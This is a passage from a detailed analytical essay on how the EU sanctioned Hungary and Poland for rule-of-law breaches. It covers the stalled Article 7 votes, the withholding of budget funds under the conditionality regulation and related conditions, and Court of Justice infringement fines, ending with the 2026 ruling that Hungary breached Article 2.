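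The argument starts from the purpose of Article 354, which excludes the accused state from the vote because nobody should judge their own case. If two governments face similar accusations and have promised to veto each other's punishment, each has a stake in the other's case. When Poland votes to protect Hungary, it also preserves the Hungarian veto that protects Poland. If both can vote on each other, a breach finding becomes impossible against either, arguably when the EU needs it most. Excluding both states would let the other 25 leaders decide each case.

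One objection to excluding Poland from a vote on Hungary comes from the treaty's wording. Article 354 bars the representative of "the Member State in question", in the singular, and Article 7 uses the same words for the state whose conduct is at issue, which in this case is Hungary. The governments that drafted the treaties could have excluded every state under an Article 7 procedure, but they did not. Excluding Poland would also deprive it of a vote before anyone had found a breach, although Article 7(3) allows voting rights to be suspended only after such a finding. If an accusation were enough to exclude a state, nine governments could remove the opposition to a sanction by making proposals against every state likely to oppose it.

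A narrower rule could guard against tactical accusations by excluding only states that had already received a risk finding, since that takes 21 votes. But this rule has no basis in the wording either, and the Council never made a risk finding against Hungary or Poland. The treaties allow a sanctioned state to challenge an Article 7 decision in the EU's court on procedural grounds, and the exclusion of a friendly voter would be an obvious ground for complaint. The argument from purpose explains why the existing rule is badly designed for two accused states, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of that rule. Nobody tested this argument, and it stopped being useful against Hungary when Slovakia replaced Poland as the likely veto, because Slovakia was not accused of anything.

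### Why governments avoided the four-fifths vote

Hungary and Poland shielding each other cannot explain why the Council never voted on a risk finding, because even five opposing members could not have blocked one. Parliament stated in a 2022 resolution that the Council did not need unanimity to identify a risk. Members passed the resolution by 426 votes to 133, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Ongoing hearings under Article 7(1) TEU regarding Poland and Hungary* (2022).

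The supporters of a vote may not have had the 21 governments they needed. No public count exists, but a simple majority of governments' ambassadors can put a hearing on the Council's agenda, and Coman and Thinus report that only a few votes decided the matter for Hungary's first hearings. If a bare majority for a discussion was hard to find in 2019, a four-fifths majority for a formal accusation was probably out of reach. A failed vote would have been worse for the procedure's supporters than no vote, since Orbán could have presented it as an acquittal.

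Support for a finding against Hungary may have grown later. Several governments demanded strong action at the hearing of May 2025, as Zsiros (2025) reports in *EU countries 'losing patience' as Hungary grilled on Pride march*, and about twenty signed a joint statement against Hungarian legislation that restricted Pride marches. That was close to the required 21, but signing a statement about one law commits a government to less than finding that a fellow member threatens the EU's values. Six civil society groups, including the International Commission of Jurists, asked the Council to hold the vote at that time, according to ICJ's *EU* (2025), but the Council did not hold it.

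A government that voted for a risk finding would also have risked losing Hungary's cooperation for a modest result. The finding carries no penalty, and the breach finding that could lead to one would probably have been vetoed. The other members needed Hungary's agreement on decisions that require unanimity, such as sanctions against Russia. Libertatea reports that in February 2026 Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, rejected calls to take away Hungary's vote and hoped to persuade it to support a set of measures it was blocking. By then the EU could also withhold money by qualified majority under a budget regulation, which made Article 7 less necessary.

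An earlier failure may have added to the caution. In 2000, before the warning stage existed, the other fourteen members cut bilateral political contacts with Austria's government because the far-right Freedom Party had joined it. They lifted the measures after seven months, with the party still in office.

Ministers in the Council usually negotiate until nobody openly objects and seldom insist on a vote, which made delay easy. Coman and Thinus found that some governments holding the Council presidency avoided Article 7 to seem neutral or because they had rule-of-law problems at home. The treaty allowed this, since it says the Council "may" make a finding and sets no deadline. In November 2025 Parliament argued, in a report passed by 415 votes to 193, that continued inaction might itself break EU law, according to EUobserver's *EU Parliament reaffirms and strengthens calls to act against Hungary*.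 That claim would be hard to win in court because the treaty permits the Council to make a finding but does not require it to.

These explanations are hard to separate, because a minister who expects to lose a vote and one who dislikes confrontation will both prefer another hearing. The lack of a reliable majority best fits the early years. By 2025, when more governments were openly impatient, the need for Hungary's cooperation and the likely veto at the next stage probably mattered more.

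### Whether the hearings had any effect

Some diplomats think hearings have value even without a vote. One told Coman and Thinus that a formal hearing shows the accused government that the others do not intend to drop the case. Ministers had largely kept quiet about Hungary in the early 2010s, but after 2019 its government regularly had to answer their questions about its courts and media. The practice also became hard to stop. By the early 2020s, at least one update in each six-month term was normal, and interviewees could not imagine a government holding the Council presidency ignoring the subject entirely. JCMS Blog's *The Powers of the Council of the EU Presidency* also describes hearings as a way for ministers to monitor backsliding governments.

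Hungary's EU affairs minister, János Bóka, publicly dismissed the procedure as a tool for "political hysteria and pressure", according to Hungary Today's *Rule of Law Procedure against the Government* (2025). The government may have been more worried in private. The investigative outlet VSquare, citing unnamed sources close to the government, reported that Orbán had come to see Article 7 as a genuine threat and feared how the opposition Tisza party might use it in the 2026 election, according to IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*. Orbán reportedly feared the loss of voting rights, so the hearings mattered as a reminder that this sanction remained possible.

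There is little sign that the hearings changed Hungary's policies. After the eighth hearing, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said the concerns had worsened, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU to maintain Article 7 procedure over Hungary's 'rule of law breaches'* (2025). In November 2025 he told Parliament that Hungary had made no progress on seven of the eight recommendations in the Commission's 2024 rule-of-law report. One possible exception is the postponement of a bill that would have let the government restrict organisations that receive foreign money. McGrath raised the bill after the May 2025 hearing, and Fidesz postponed it in early June. But the bill had also drawn large protests in Budapest, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the hearing caused the postponement.

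## Withholding EU money from a member state

In 2020, while the Article 7 cases against Hungary and Poland were stalled, the EU adopted another sanction, which a single ally of the accused government cannot veto. *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092*, usually called the conditionality regulation, lets the EU withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law endanger the EU budget. It has applied since January 2021, and the EU has used it once, against Hungary.

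### A breach that touches the budget

The regulation applies only if a breach of the rule of law affects the sound management of the EU budget or the protection of the EU's financial interests, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". If a government fills the court that hears disputes over public contracts with its own supporters, a firm that unfairly loses an EU-funded contract has no impartial court to turn to, and the link to the budget is direct. If the same government takes over the body that licenses broadcasters, it may do democracy just as much harm, but the Commission would struggle to trace that harm to EU money. Hungary's media laws and redrawn voting districts mostly fall into this second category.

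The Commission first sends the state its evidence, and the state can reply and offer remedies. If these do not satisfy the Commission, it proposes measures proportionate to the effect on the budget. The Council then has one month, or up to three in exceptional cases, to decide by qualified majority. The accused state keeps its vote, but to block a measure it needs at least three allies, and the group must represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Any thirteen states can also block it, whatever their population. Two governments therefore cannot block a measure by themselves, and even four may be too few, since Hungary, Poland, Italy and Slovakia together have only about a quarter of the population.

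The Commission's first draft, from 2018, was even stronger. A sanction would have taken effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it. The governments reversed this, so a sanction now needs a qualified majority in favour.

### The compromise of December 2020

Hungary and Poland could not block the regulation, which needed only a qualified majority, so in November 2020 they blocked the EU's 2021–2027 budget, which needed unanimity, along with a €750 billion pandemic recovery fund. The other governments badly wanted both, and the leaders reached a compromise at a summit on 10 and 11 December. They kept the regulation's text unchanged but declared that the Commission would propose no sanctions until it had written guidelines on applying the regulation and, if any state challenged it, until the Court of Justice had ruled.

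Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in court in March 2021. Parliament thought a summit declaration could not put a law on hold, and it sued the Commission that October for failing to act. *EP Drops Rule-Of-Law Lawsuit against Hungary* (Őry, 2022) reports that Parliament's leaders decided to drop the case in May 2022 and that its legal service had considered the grounds fragile. The Commission had already opened proceedings against Hungary on 27 April 2022, sixteen months after the regulation began to apply and about three weeks after Orbán won another election.

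The Court had upheld the regulation on 16 February 2022, dismissing challenges from Hungary (C-156/21) and Poland (C-157/21). The two governments argued that the EU had no power to pass it, that it bypassed Article 7, and that "the rule of law" was too vague to enforce. On the first point, the Court held that the treaties allow the EU to make financial rules for its budget, and that a rule protecting the budget from the effects of bad courts and unpunished corruption is a financial rule.

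The Court's answer on Article 7 depended on the same link to the budget. The EU may create a further procedure to protect its values if the aim and subject differ from those of Article 7. Article 7 covers serious breaches of any of the EU's founding values, whereas the regulation covers only one value, and only where money is at stake. The EU therefore could not remove the budget test to reach media laws or elections, because the regulation would then come close to being an easier version of Article 7. The Court answered the objection about vagueness by pointing to its long case law on what the rule of law requires. On the Copenhagen dilemma, it said that a state cannot satisfy the EU's values in order to join and then disregard them.

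### Two conditions that the Commission applies itself

The EU withheld larger sums under two other laws. The first governs the pandemic recovery fund. Each government drew up a plan of investments and reforms, the Council approved it, and the Commission pays in instalments as the state reaches the plan's milestones. The Council required Hungary to reach 27 of its milestones, on corruption and the courts, before it could receive any regular payment. Poland's plan required it to abolish the Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber and give a new hearing to the judges the chamber had punished.

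The second law covers cohesion funds, the EU's money for poorer regions. It makes reimbursement depend on "enabling conditions", including that the state effectively applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter guarantees access to an independent court, academic freedom, asylum and equal treatment, so this condition covers much more than corruption. Lobina and Martínez (2026) note that about €700 million of Hungary's cohesion money depended on restoring the rights of LGBTQI+ people.

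Bakó, in *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality*, stresses that the Commission withheld money under both laws without a Council vote.

| Lever | Legal test | Who decides | Held from Hungary | Held from Poland | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditionality regulation | A rule-of-law breach affects the EU budget, or seriously risks it, in a sufficiently direct way | Council, by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal | About €6.3 billion | Nothing | Hungary: December 2022 to October 2026 |
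| Recovery fund | The state has reached the milestones in its plan | Council approves the plan, Commission decides on payments | €5.8 billion in grants, later about €10 billion with loans | About €35 billion, later about €60 billion | Hungary: from December 2022. Poland: June 2022 to February 2024 |
| Charter condition on cohesion funds | The state effectively applies the Charter of Fundamental Rights | Commission | About €22 billion, less €10.2 billion released in December 2023 | About €76 billion | Hungary: from December 2022. Poland: 2022 to February 2024 |

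The sums for Hungary overlap, because the €6.3 billion is also cohesion money. Hungary had to meet two separate sets of conditions before that money could be released. Both countries continued to receive farm subsidies, advances and payments from the previous EU budget.

### The suspension of December 2022

The Commission's case against Hungary was mainly about public contracts. It argued that too many tenders had a single bidder, controls on conflicts of interest were weak and prosecutors seldom pursued high-level corruption. In September 2022 it proposed suspending 65% of the commitments to three cohesion programmes, worth about €7.5 billion. It chose programmes for the environment, transport and regional development, where the government would spend most of the money through public contracts. Hungary offered seventeen remedies, including an Integrity Authority to oversee EU-funded procurement.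 On 30 November the Commission concluded that Hungary had not carried out important parts of these remedies and kept its proposal at 65%.

The Council settled on 55%, or about €6.3 billion, citing Hungary's partial progress. In the same week, Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies, and the other governments approved its recovery plan. Hungary would have lost most of its recovery grants if the plan had not been approved by the end of the year.

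The decision also barred the Commission from making new commitments to Hungary's public-interest foundations. In 2021 the government had handed many state universities to such foundations, whose boards included serving politicians. The ban kept those universities out of new projects under the EU's student exchange programme, Erasmus+, and its research programme, Horizon Europe, but existing projects continued.

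Six of the universities sued, and on 30 September 2026 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected all six claims. The universities had argued that none of them had broken any rule. The judges answered that Hungary had failed across the whole system to prevent conflicts of interest, and that board members had enough say over budgets and staff to steer EU-funded research or the choice of exchange students, according to 444's *Az EU bírósága elutasította a kekvás egyetemek keresetét* (2026). Portfolio's *Lesöpörte az Európai Unió Törvényszéke az Erasmus-ügyben a magyar felperesek érvelését* (2026) reports that the EU can act before anyone misuses its money if the system creates a real risk. If the ruling stands, this broad reading of "sufficiently direct" will make the regulation easier to use.

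The EU budgets its commitments year by year, and under the regulation a suspended commitment lapses if the suspension lasts beyond the end of the second year after its budget year. Hungary lost just over €1 billion from the 2022 budget this way at the end of 2024, and a similar amount a year later. The Council lifted the suspension in October 2026, after a change of government. That freed €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026), but Hungary had permanently lost the other €2.1 billion.

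The deadline for using withheld money gives a government a reason to reform quickly, which the Article 7 hearings never did. Once the money lapses, the EU loses this leverage because it can no longer offer the money as a reward for reform.

### The release of December 2023

In May 2023 Hungary passed a judicial reform that gave more power to its National Judicial Council, a body of judges elected by other judges. On 13 December the Commission decided that the reform satisfied the charter condition on independent courts and made about €10.2 billion of cohesion money available. It never published the decision, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*.

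The EU's leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and whether to give it €50 billion in aid. Hungary could veto either. Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the talks. He then vetoed the aid, but accepted it seven weeks later.

Casert reports in *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds* that members of Parliament from several groups said Hungary had not met its commitments and the Commission had used the money as a bargaining chip. The Commission replied that it had "acted in full compliance with EU law" (Eunews, *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court*, 2024) and denied any connection with Ukraine.

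The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a trade. The cohesion rules give the Commission three months to assess a state's claim that it has met a condition, so the Commission was not entirely free to choose the date. On the same day, it decided to keep the €6.3 billion suspended. If it was trying to trade money for Orbán's consent, it got half of what it wanted. But the Commission could have avoided the appearance of a trade by asking Hungary for proof that the new rules worked in practice, which would have taken months.

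Parliament can win its lawsuit, case C-225/24, without proving a trade. On 12 February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose opinions advise the judges but do not bind them, proposed that the Court annul the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she argued that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and authorities are applying them, and that it must show how the state has met each condition. This standard would have ruled out a release based mainly on a new statute. It would also address the complaint that candidates and members pass the right laws and then carry on as before.

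The Court had not ruled by August 2026, when eucrim's *Case C-225/24* still listed the case at the opinion stage. By then Péter Magyar had succeeded Orbán. In June Magyar said he would ask Parliament to withdraw the suit or at least seek a pause, so that the previous government's decisions did not put Hungary's money at risk, according to Reuters' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*. If the Court annuls the decision to release the funds, Magyar's government could bear the loss even though it had no part in that decision.

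### Does money succeed where votes fail?

The case for financial sanctions is that they avoid the unanimity requirement that made Article 7 ineffective, and they take away something a government needs. In the earlier arithmetic model, withholding money should raise both p, the probability of a sanction, and S, the loss from it. This works only if the state depends on the funds, other governments cannot bargain the decision away, and the loss reaches the people in power.

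Hungary depended on the funds, though less than the headline sums suggest. Spread over the seven years of the budget, €6.3 billion is €0.9 billion a year, or about 0.5% of Hungary's output in 2022. All three levers together held about €28 billion at the start, or €4 billion a year and 2.4% of output. Orbán's government took a loss of that size seriously. It set up the Integrity Authority and reformed the judicial council within about a year of the Commission's notice, while seven years of Article 7 proceedings produced perhaps one postponed bill.

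But Hungary's government refused the concessions that mattered more to its hold on power. It let €2.1 billion lapse rather than satisfy the Commission on conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks. It also stayed out of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, an optional body that investigates fraud against the EU budget. Similarly, Poland's PiS government replaced the disciplinary chamber in 2022 under pressure from the recovery fund and court fines, but kept the politically chosen council that nominated judges. In *Safeguarding the Rule of Law in the European Union*, a master's thesis comparing the two countries, Ahmadzada (2025) likewise concludes that the regulation had limited effect where the executive dominated, and that Poland moved closer to EU norms mainly with the change of government in 2023.

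Members also differ in how much they depend on EU money. Germany and the Netherlands pay in far more than they receive, so the EU has little to withhold from them. If a rich member stopped meeting the entry conditions, the EU would again have to rely on Article 7 and the courts.

The claim that financial decisions are safe from bargaining is the weakest part of the argument. Qualified majority voting removes the ally's veto over the sanction, but the accused government keeps its own veto over decisions that still require unanimity. Hungary used that veto over the budget in 2020, over the Ukraine loan and the company tax in 2022, and over Ukraine again in 2023. Each time its funding terms improved, although only the first concession was openly part of a deal. Bakó adds that political favour can influence funding decisions without any veto. She cites the European Court of Auditors, which found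 the EU's use of these tools inconsistent and poorly documented, and points out that the Commission released Poland's money before any meaningful judicial reform.

The Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary under its own powers after a year, while the suspension decided by the Council lasted almost four. The Commission might have been expected to hold out longer, since it has no other governments to placate. The rules for ending a Council suspension probably helped it last. Lifting one takes a Commission proposal and another qualified majority, so a bargain with either body alone is not enough. If nobody acts, the suspension continues, whereas under Article 7 inaction had protected the accused government.

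It is harder to say whether the loss falls on the government or on citizens. The regulation requires a sanctioned government to keep paying, at its own expense, the farmers, towns and companies it has promised EU money. This protects people with existing claims, but not those who would have benefited from a road or research grant that was never funded. Students and researchers at foundation universities such as Debrecen lost opportunities because of board members they did not choose. The General Court replied that the measure protects the budget and is not a punishment, and that Hungary's other universities and their students remained eligible. That is a good legal answer, but it does not make up for what the affected students lost.

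A government can also blame the EU for the loss. Bóka, Orbán's EU affairs minister, asked why Hungarian members of Parliament wanted to keep Hungarians from "a single penny" of the money they were entitled to, according to Daily News Hungary. Some evidence on whether such appeals work comes from Poland. Research by Stiansen and colleagues (2024), cited by Ahmadzada, found that EU enforcement there, including decisions on funding, did not significantly raise or lower support for the PiS government.

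Hungary's election of April 2026 suggests the opposite. Reuters reports that unblocking the money was one of Magyar's main promises, after three years of economic stagnation. His party won enough seats to change the constitution. Voters had many other reasons to want a change after sixteen years, so nobody can say how much the frozen money contributed. If it did contribute, it was because the citizens whom the argument was meant to protect felt the loss and blamed the government. Withholding money can work this way only if the government can still lose an election. It is also slow, since the vote came more than three years after the suspension.

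The funds also reached the ruling party more directly. Il Foglio's editorial *Funds released to Hungary* (2026) says that much of the EU's money for Hungary went to oligarchs close to Orbán. This fits Haglund and colleagues' earlier account of how Fidesz built its support. Suspending money for programmes that run on public contracts cuts off some of that income while doing less harm to everyone else. By this measure, the Council chose its three programmes well in 2022, but the ban on the foundations was less well aimed.

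### The dispute over the 2028–2034 budget

The recovery fund stops paying at the end of 2026, and the rules for cohesion money apply to a budget that ends a year later, but the conditionality regulation has no expiry date. In July 2025 the Commission proposed merging most cohesion and farm money into a single plan for each country from 2028, and making payment depend on respect for the rule of law and the charter. The charter condition had not covered farm subsidies, so the proposal would let the EU withhold far more money.

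Italy rejects making EU money conditional on the rule of law. On 22 September 2026, the day before the Commission proposed releasing Hungary's €4.2 billion, Italy's minister for European affairs, Tommaso Foti, said that "no form of financial conditionality of any kind is admissible" on this issue. Il Foglio called Foti's position deeply concerning and argued that Italian taxpayers have an interest in keeping their money away from corrupt governments.

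Bakó thinks that conditionality may be necessary, but warns that opaque and politically driven decisions replace trust between members with suspicion, and that the EU's internal divisions will deepen if the sanctions seem to fall only on eastern members. She also expects resentment in candidate countries, where people value membership partly for the money. A country could meet every entry condition and still find its funds in question years later. But this is also the main attraction of conditionality for dealing with relapse, because the EU can still withhold part of the value of membership after a state has joined.

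Italy cannot repeal the conditionality regulation alone, since repeal requires a Commission proposal, a qualified majority and Parliament's agreement. The rules for the new national plans also need only a qualified majority. But the budget itself requires unanimity, so Italy could do what Hungary and Poland did in 2020 and withhold its consent until the others weaken the conditions. It would have somewhat less leverage than they had, because nothing like the recovery fund depends on the vote, and if the governments have not agreed by the end of 2027, the treaty extends the spending limits of the old budget's last year.

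## Court judgments and daily fines against member states

The EU's Court of Justice can rule against a member state and fine it without a vote by the other governments. Hungary and Poland could block sanctions against each other under Article 7, but not court rulings. The Commission decides whether to sue, and the judges decide the case. However, the judges can apply only the rules within their jurisdiction, and they rely on governments and national courts to carry out most of their orders.

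### From the first letter to the fine

An infringement case starts with a letter of formal notice, in which the Commission describes the suspected breach and usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion with its full legal argument and a final deadline. After that, it can sue under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. By its own count, the Commission settles more than nine in ten cases before they reach the Court. One member state can also sue another, as the Czech Republic did over a Polish coal mine.

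The Court usually takes about two years to rule. If it finds that the state has broken EU law, the state must comply, but there is usually no fine at this stage. If the state does not comply, the Commission sends another letter and brings a second case under Article 260. The Court can then impose a lump sum, a penalty payment that grows every day until the state complies, or both. It can fine a state in the first judgment only if the government has failed to report how it put a directive into national law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Asylum policy*, 2024).

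Two full cases take a long time. The Commission sent its first letter about Hungary's asylum rules in December 2015, won the first case in December 2020 and obtained a fine in June 2024.

Interim orders under Article 279 are much faster. While a case is pending, the Court can order a state to suspend the disputed law if the Commission has a plausible case and waiting for the judgment would cause serious harm. The Court's Vice-President can issue such an order alone, within weeks. In a 2017 ruling on logging in Poland's Białowieża forest, the Court established that it could back an interim order with a daily fine.

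| Case | First letter | First order or judgment | Fine | What the state did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary's retirement of judges (C-286/12) | January 2012 | Judgment, November 2012 | None | Changed the law, but most judges did not return to their posts |
| Poland's Supreme Court (C-619/18) | July 2018 | Interim order, October 2018 | None | Reinstated the judges by January 2019 |
| Poland's disciplinary chamber (C-204/21) | April 2020 | Interim order, July 2021 | €1 million a day from November 2021, halved in April 2023 | Abolished the chamber in 2022 but kept other disputed rules |
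| Hungary's asylum rules (C-808/18 and C-123/22) | December 2015 | Judgment, December 2020 | €200 million plus €1 million a day from June 2024 | Kept its restrictions and refused to pay |

### Two laws that retired judges early

When Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, the Commission faced the common difficulty of finding a specific EU rule that the change broke. It used the ban on age discrimination at work and won in less than ten months. Barrett (2025), in *Case C-123/22, Comm'n v. Hung. (C.J.E.U.)*, notes that the Commission has generally based its cases against Hungary on detailed legislation rather than the EU's underlying values.

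By then most of the judges had already left, and the Commission had not asked for an interim order to keep them in place. In 2013 Hungary set a new retirement age of 65, to be phased in over ten years, and let the judges choose between reinstatement and a year's pay. Those who had run a court could return to that position only if it was still vacant. Most of the judges did not return to their old posts, and the Commission closed the case that November. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for discrimination against an individual, but it did not restore the courts' former leadership.

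The Commission had a better legal argument when Poland lowered the retirement age for its Supreme Court. In February 2018, in a case about the pay of Portuguese judges, the Court had held that national courts which may rule on EU law must be independent. It based the ruling on Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires states to provide effective legal remedies. The Polish law affected 27 of the 72 sitting judges, and the president could let individual judges stay on without giving reasons. The Commission sued on 2 October 2018. On 19 October the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to suspend the law and let the judges return.

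The Supreme Court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, called her colleagues back to work within days. Parliament then passed a law reinstating them, which took effect on 1 January 2019, so Poland had already reversed the policy when it lost the case that June. The order came before the government had replaced the retired judges, whereas the Hungarian judgment came after new people had filled many of the senior posts. PiS also gave up fairly little by obeying, because it kept the politically chosen judicial council and the disciplinary chamber and could still influence the courts through them.

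### Poland's disciplinary chamber

The government resisted much longer when the Court ordered it in July 2021 to suspend the disciplinary chamber's powers over judges. On 27 October the Court's Vice-President fined it €1 million a day, starting on 3 November, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025).

The daily fine accumulated for seven months before Poland passed a law abolishing the chamber. The law took effect in July 2022. In April 2023 the Court found that Poland had carried out a significant part of the interim order and halved the daily fine. By 5 June 2023, when the Court ruled against Poland in its final judgment, the fines totalled about €557 million before interest.

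The recovery money probably mattered more than the fine in getting the 2022 law passed. The government had already shown that it could tolerate the fine alone. The recovery money depended on the same change and was worth roughly a hundred times a year's fines, and parliament passed the law about a week after the Commission endorsed Poland's recovery plan.

Another weakness of interim fines is that they end on the day of the final judgment, even if the state has still not complied. Poland's fine of €500,000 a day therefore ended when it lost the case, and the Commission would have needed a second case under Article 260 to obtain a new one.

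### Hungary's asylum rules

Hungary required people arriving from Serbia to apply for asylum in two transit zones on the border. It admitted very few people to the zones and detained nearly all applicants there. Police also took migrants without papers to a strip of land beyond the border fence and did not apply the safeguards that EU law requires. The Court ruled against these practices in December 2020. Hungary had closed the zones that May after an earlier ruling, but then required most applicants to first declare their intention to seek asylum at a Hungarian embassy outside the EU. In 2023 the Court found that this requirement also broke EU law.

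In the second case, Hungary argued that closing the zones had removed much of the problem. It also said that, in practice, it did not expel anyone before a final decision on their asylum application. The judges replied that officials can change a practice whenever they like, so Hungary had to amend its laws.

The Commission uses a formula to decide how large a fine to request. For Hungary it multiplied a flat rate of €2,683 by 13 for seriousness, on a scale of 1 to 20, by 1 for duration, on a scale of 1 to 3, and by 0.47 for the country's ability to pay:

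2,683 × 13 × 1 × 0.47 ≈ €16,393 a day.

It calculated the lump sum from a lower flat rate of €895, without the duration factor. This came to about €5,468 for each day since the 2020 judgment, with a minimum of €1,044,000.

The Court uses the Commission's figures as a reference but does not have to follow them. It also considers seriousness, duration and ability to pay, which it judges mainly by GDP. It set the penalty at €1 million a day, 61 times the request, with €900,000 for breaking the rules on asylum applications and €100,000 for the unlawful removals. It set the lump sum at €200 million. It did not publish a calculation. Barrett describes the lump sum as more than 191 times what the Commission had sought, but this compares it with the minimum requested. At the daily rate, the Commission's request had grown to about €7 million by the day of the judgment, so the Court awarded about 29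 times as much.

The judges justified these sums by finding that Hungary had deliberately evaded a whole common policy and shifted the work and expense of asylum onto other members. They said that breaching the solidarity a state accepts when it joins "strikes at the very root of the EU legal order". This reasoning is close to the idea of backsliding, although Fidesz had not taken control of the state by changing asylum law.

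A fine of €1 million a day adds up to €365 million a year. That is slightly less than 0.2% of Hungary's 2024 GDP of about €206 billion, and about 6% of the roughly €6 billion a year that Hungary received from the EU before the freezes. The EU was withholding about ten times as much at the start of the funding dispute. In terms of the earlier model, the probability of the sanction, p, was almost 1, because the fine ran every day without a vote. But the loss, S, was too small. Orbán's government valued its border policy more than the money and could also use the fine in its campaign against Brussels. On the day of the judgment, Orbán said that illegal migrants seemed to matter more to "Brussels bureaucrats" than European citizens did, as Euronews (2024) reported.

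By June 2026 the total had reached €930 million, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. At the same rate, it passed €1.1 billion in early December, before interest. Nearly €200 million of that had accumulated under Péter Magyar's government, which inherited the rules and had not yet changed them.

Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026) reports that Hungary and the Commission were close to a deal. The embassy rule and the declared migration emergency both expire at the end of 2026, and the government's draft 2027 budget contains no money for the fine. Magyar had suggested in September that Hungary might suspend the measures briefly, perhaps for a single day, and then introduce equally strict rules that complied with EU law. Experts doubted that letting the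 measures lapse would satisfy the Court, according to Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026).

Their doubts seem justified, because the 2024 judgment also requires Hungary to amend an unclear provision on applicants' right to stay in the country during an appeal, and the expiry of two temporary measures would not do that. The plan has some support in case law, though. In a Portuguese case in 2014, the Court held that when a state replaces a law it has found unlawful with a different one, the Commission cannot decide on its own that the new law is also unlawful and keep collecting the old fine. If Hungary repealed everything the Court had objected to, the Commission might have to start a new infringement case against the replacement.

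### Collecting from a state that refuses to pay

The Commission first sends the state requests for payment at intervals. If a request is unpaid after 45 days, interest accrues at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points. The Commission can then subtract the debt from money the EU owes the state, a procedure called offsetting. EU financial rules allow this against anyone who owes the Commission money, so it needs no decision by the other governments.

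Hungary paid nothing voluntarily, as the Commission's budget department confirmed in early 2025 in its reply to a request for access to documents, Szabó (2025), *Regarding the Execution of the Judgment of the Court of Justice*. By then the Commission had billed Hungary for seven months of daily fines and had deducted €293 million plus interest, which covered the lump sum and the first three months. Barrett warned that collection might be difficult because Hungary had used its vetoes to obtain concessions before. But the Commission was still making deductions in June 2026, according to Népszava.

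In February 2022, the EU for the first time deducted a member state's unpaid court fines from payments due to that country, Poland, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland under former government* (2025). Poland owed €500,000 a day for ignoring an interim order to stop mining at Turów, near the Czech border. It then reached a settlement with the Czech Republic, which withdrew its case. Poland claimed that the settlement cancelled the fine retroactively, but the Commission deducted €68.5 million.

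The General Court sided with the Commission in May 2024. It reasoned that a daily fine could not make states obey EU law if a later settlement wiped out the debt (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty*, 2024). Poland appealed, and Advocate General Juliane Kokott recommended annulling the deductions, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in January 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). If Poland had won, a government sued by a neighbour could have ignored an interim order for months and then tried to avoid the fine by settling.

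Poland also challenged about €320 million, including interest, that the Commission deducted for the disciplinary chamber fine after July 2022. It argued that the law abolishing the chamber had satisfied the interim order, or at least that the later halving of the fine should apply from the date of that law. In February 2025 the General Court rejected both arguments. It held that the reduction applied only from April 2023 and that the Commission could not accept less for partial compliance before then. This protects the fine from political bargaining, but a government that carries out part of an order must still pay the full rate until the Court changes it.

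### Can the Court enforce the founding values directly?

The values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union closely match the political conditions a state must meet to join. Until recently, the Commission could enforce these values in court only through narrower rules, such as the ban on age discrimination. In Commission v Hungary (C-769/22), the Commission asked the judges to apply the values directly to a member state.

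The case concerned a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted minors' access to content portraying homosexuality or gender change. The Commission opened proceedings in July 2021 and decided a year later to take Hungary to court. It argued that the law broke EU rules on services and data protection and violated the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also claimed a separate breach of Article 2. The European Parliament and 16 member states supported the Commission in court, a number Lobina and Martínez call unprecedented.

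In June 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court to accept the Article 2 claim. She distinguished disagreement about what a value requires, which is normal in a democracy, from denial of the value itself. She thought Hungary had denied such a value by treating LGBTI people as less deserving of equal treatment.

The judges ruled on 21 April 2026, about a week after Orbán's election defeat, and accepted every claim. For the first time, they found that a member state had separately infringed Article 2. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026), they described the law as a coordinated series of discriminatory measures that breached minority rights in a "manifest and particularly serious" way. They also rejected Hungary's argument that its national identity justified the law.

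Article 258 covers any treaty obligation, and the treaties do not exclude Article 2 from it. Critics can object that enforcing Article 2 this way bypasses Article 7, as Hungary and Poland had argued about the conditionality regulation, but the two procedures have different consequences. An Article 7 decision can take away a state's vote, while a court judgment obliges the state to end the breach and can lead to fines if it refuses. Governments therefore still control the most serious sanction.

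Río Santos (2026), in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*, observes that the ruling at first sight resembles an ordinary internal-market judgment. The Hungarian law broke several specific rules as well as Article 2, so the Commission could have won without the new claim. It remains unclear whether Article 2 alone would be enough where no detailed EU rule applies, as with Hungary's redrawing of its voting districts. Using the judgment this way would be more important, because the earlier cases largely could not be used against such measures.

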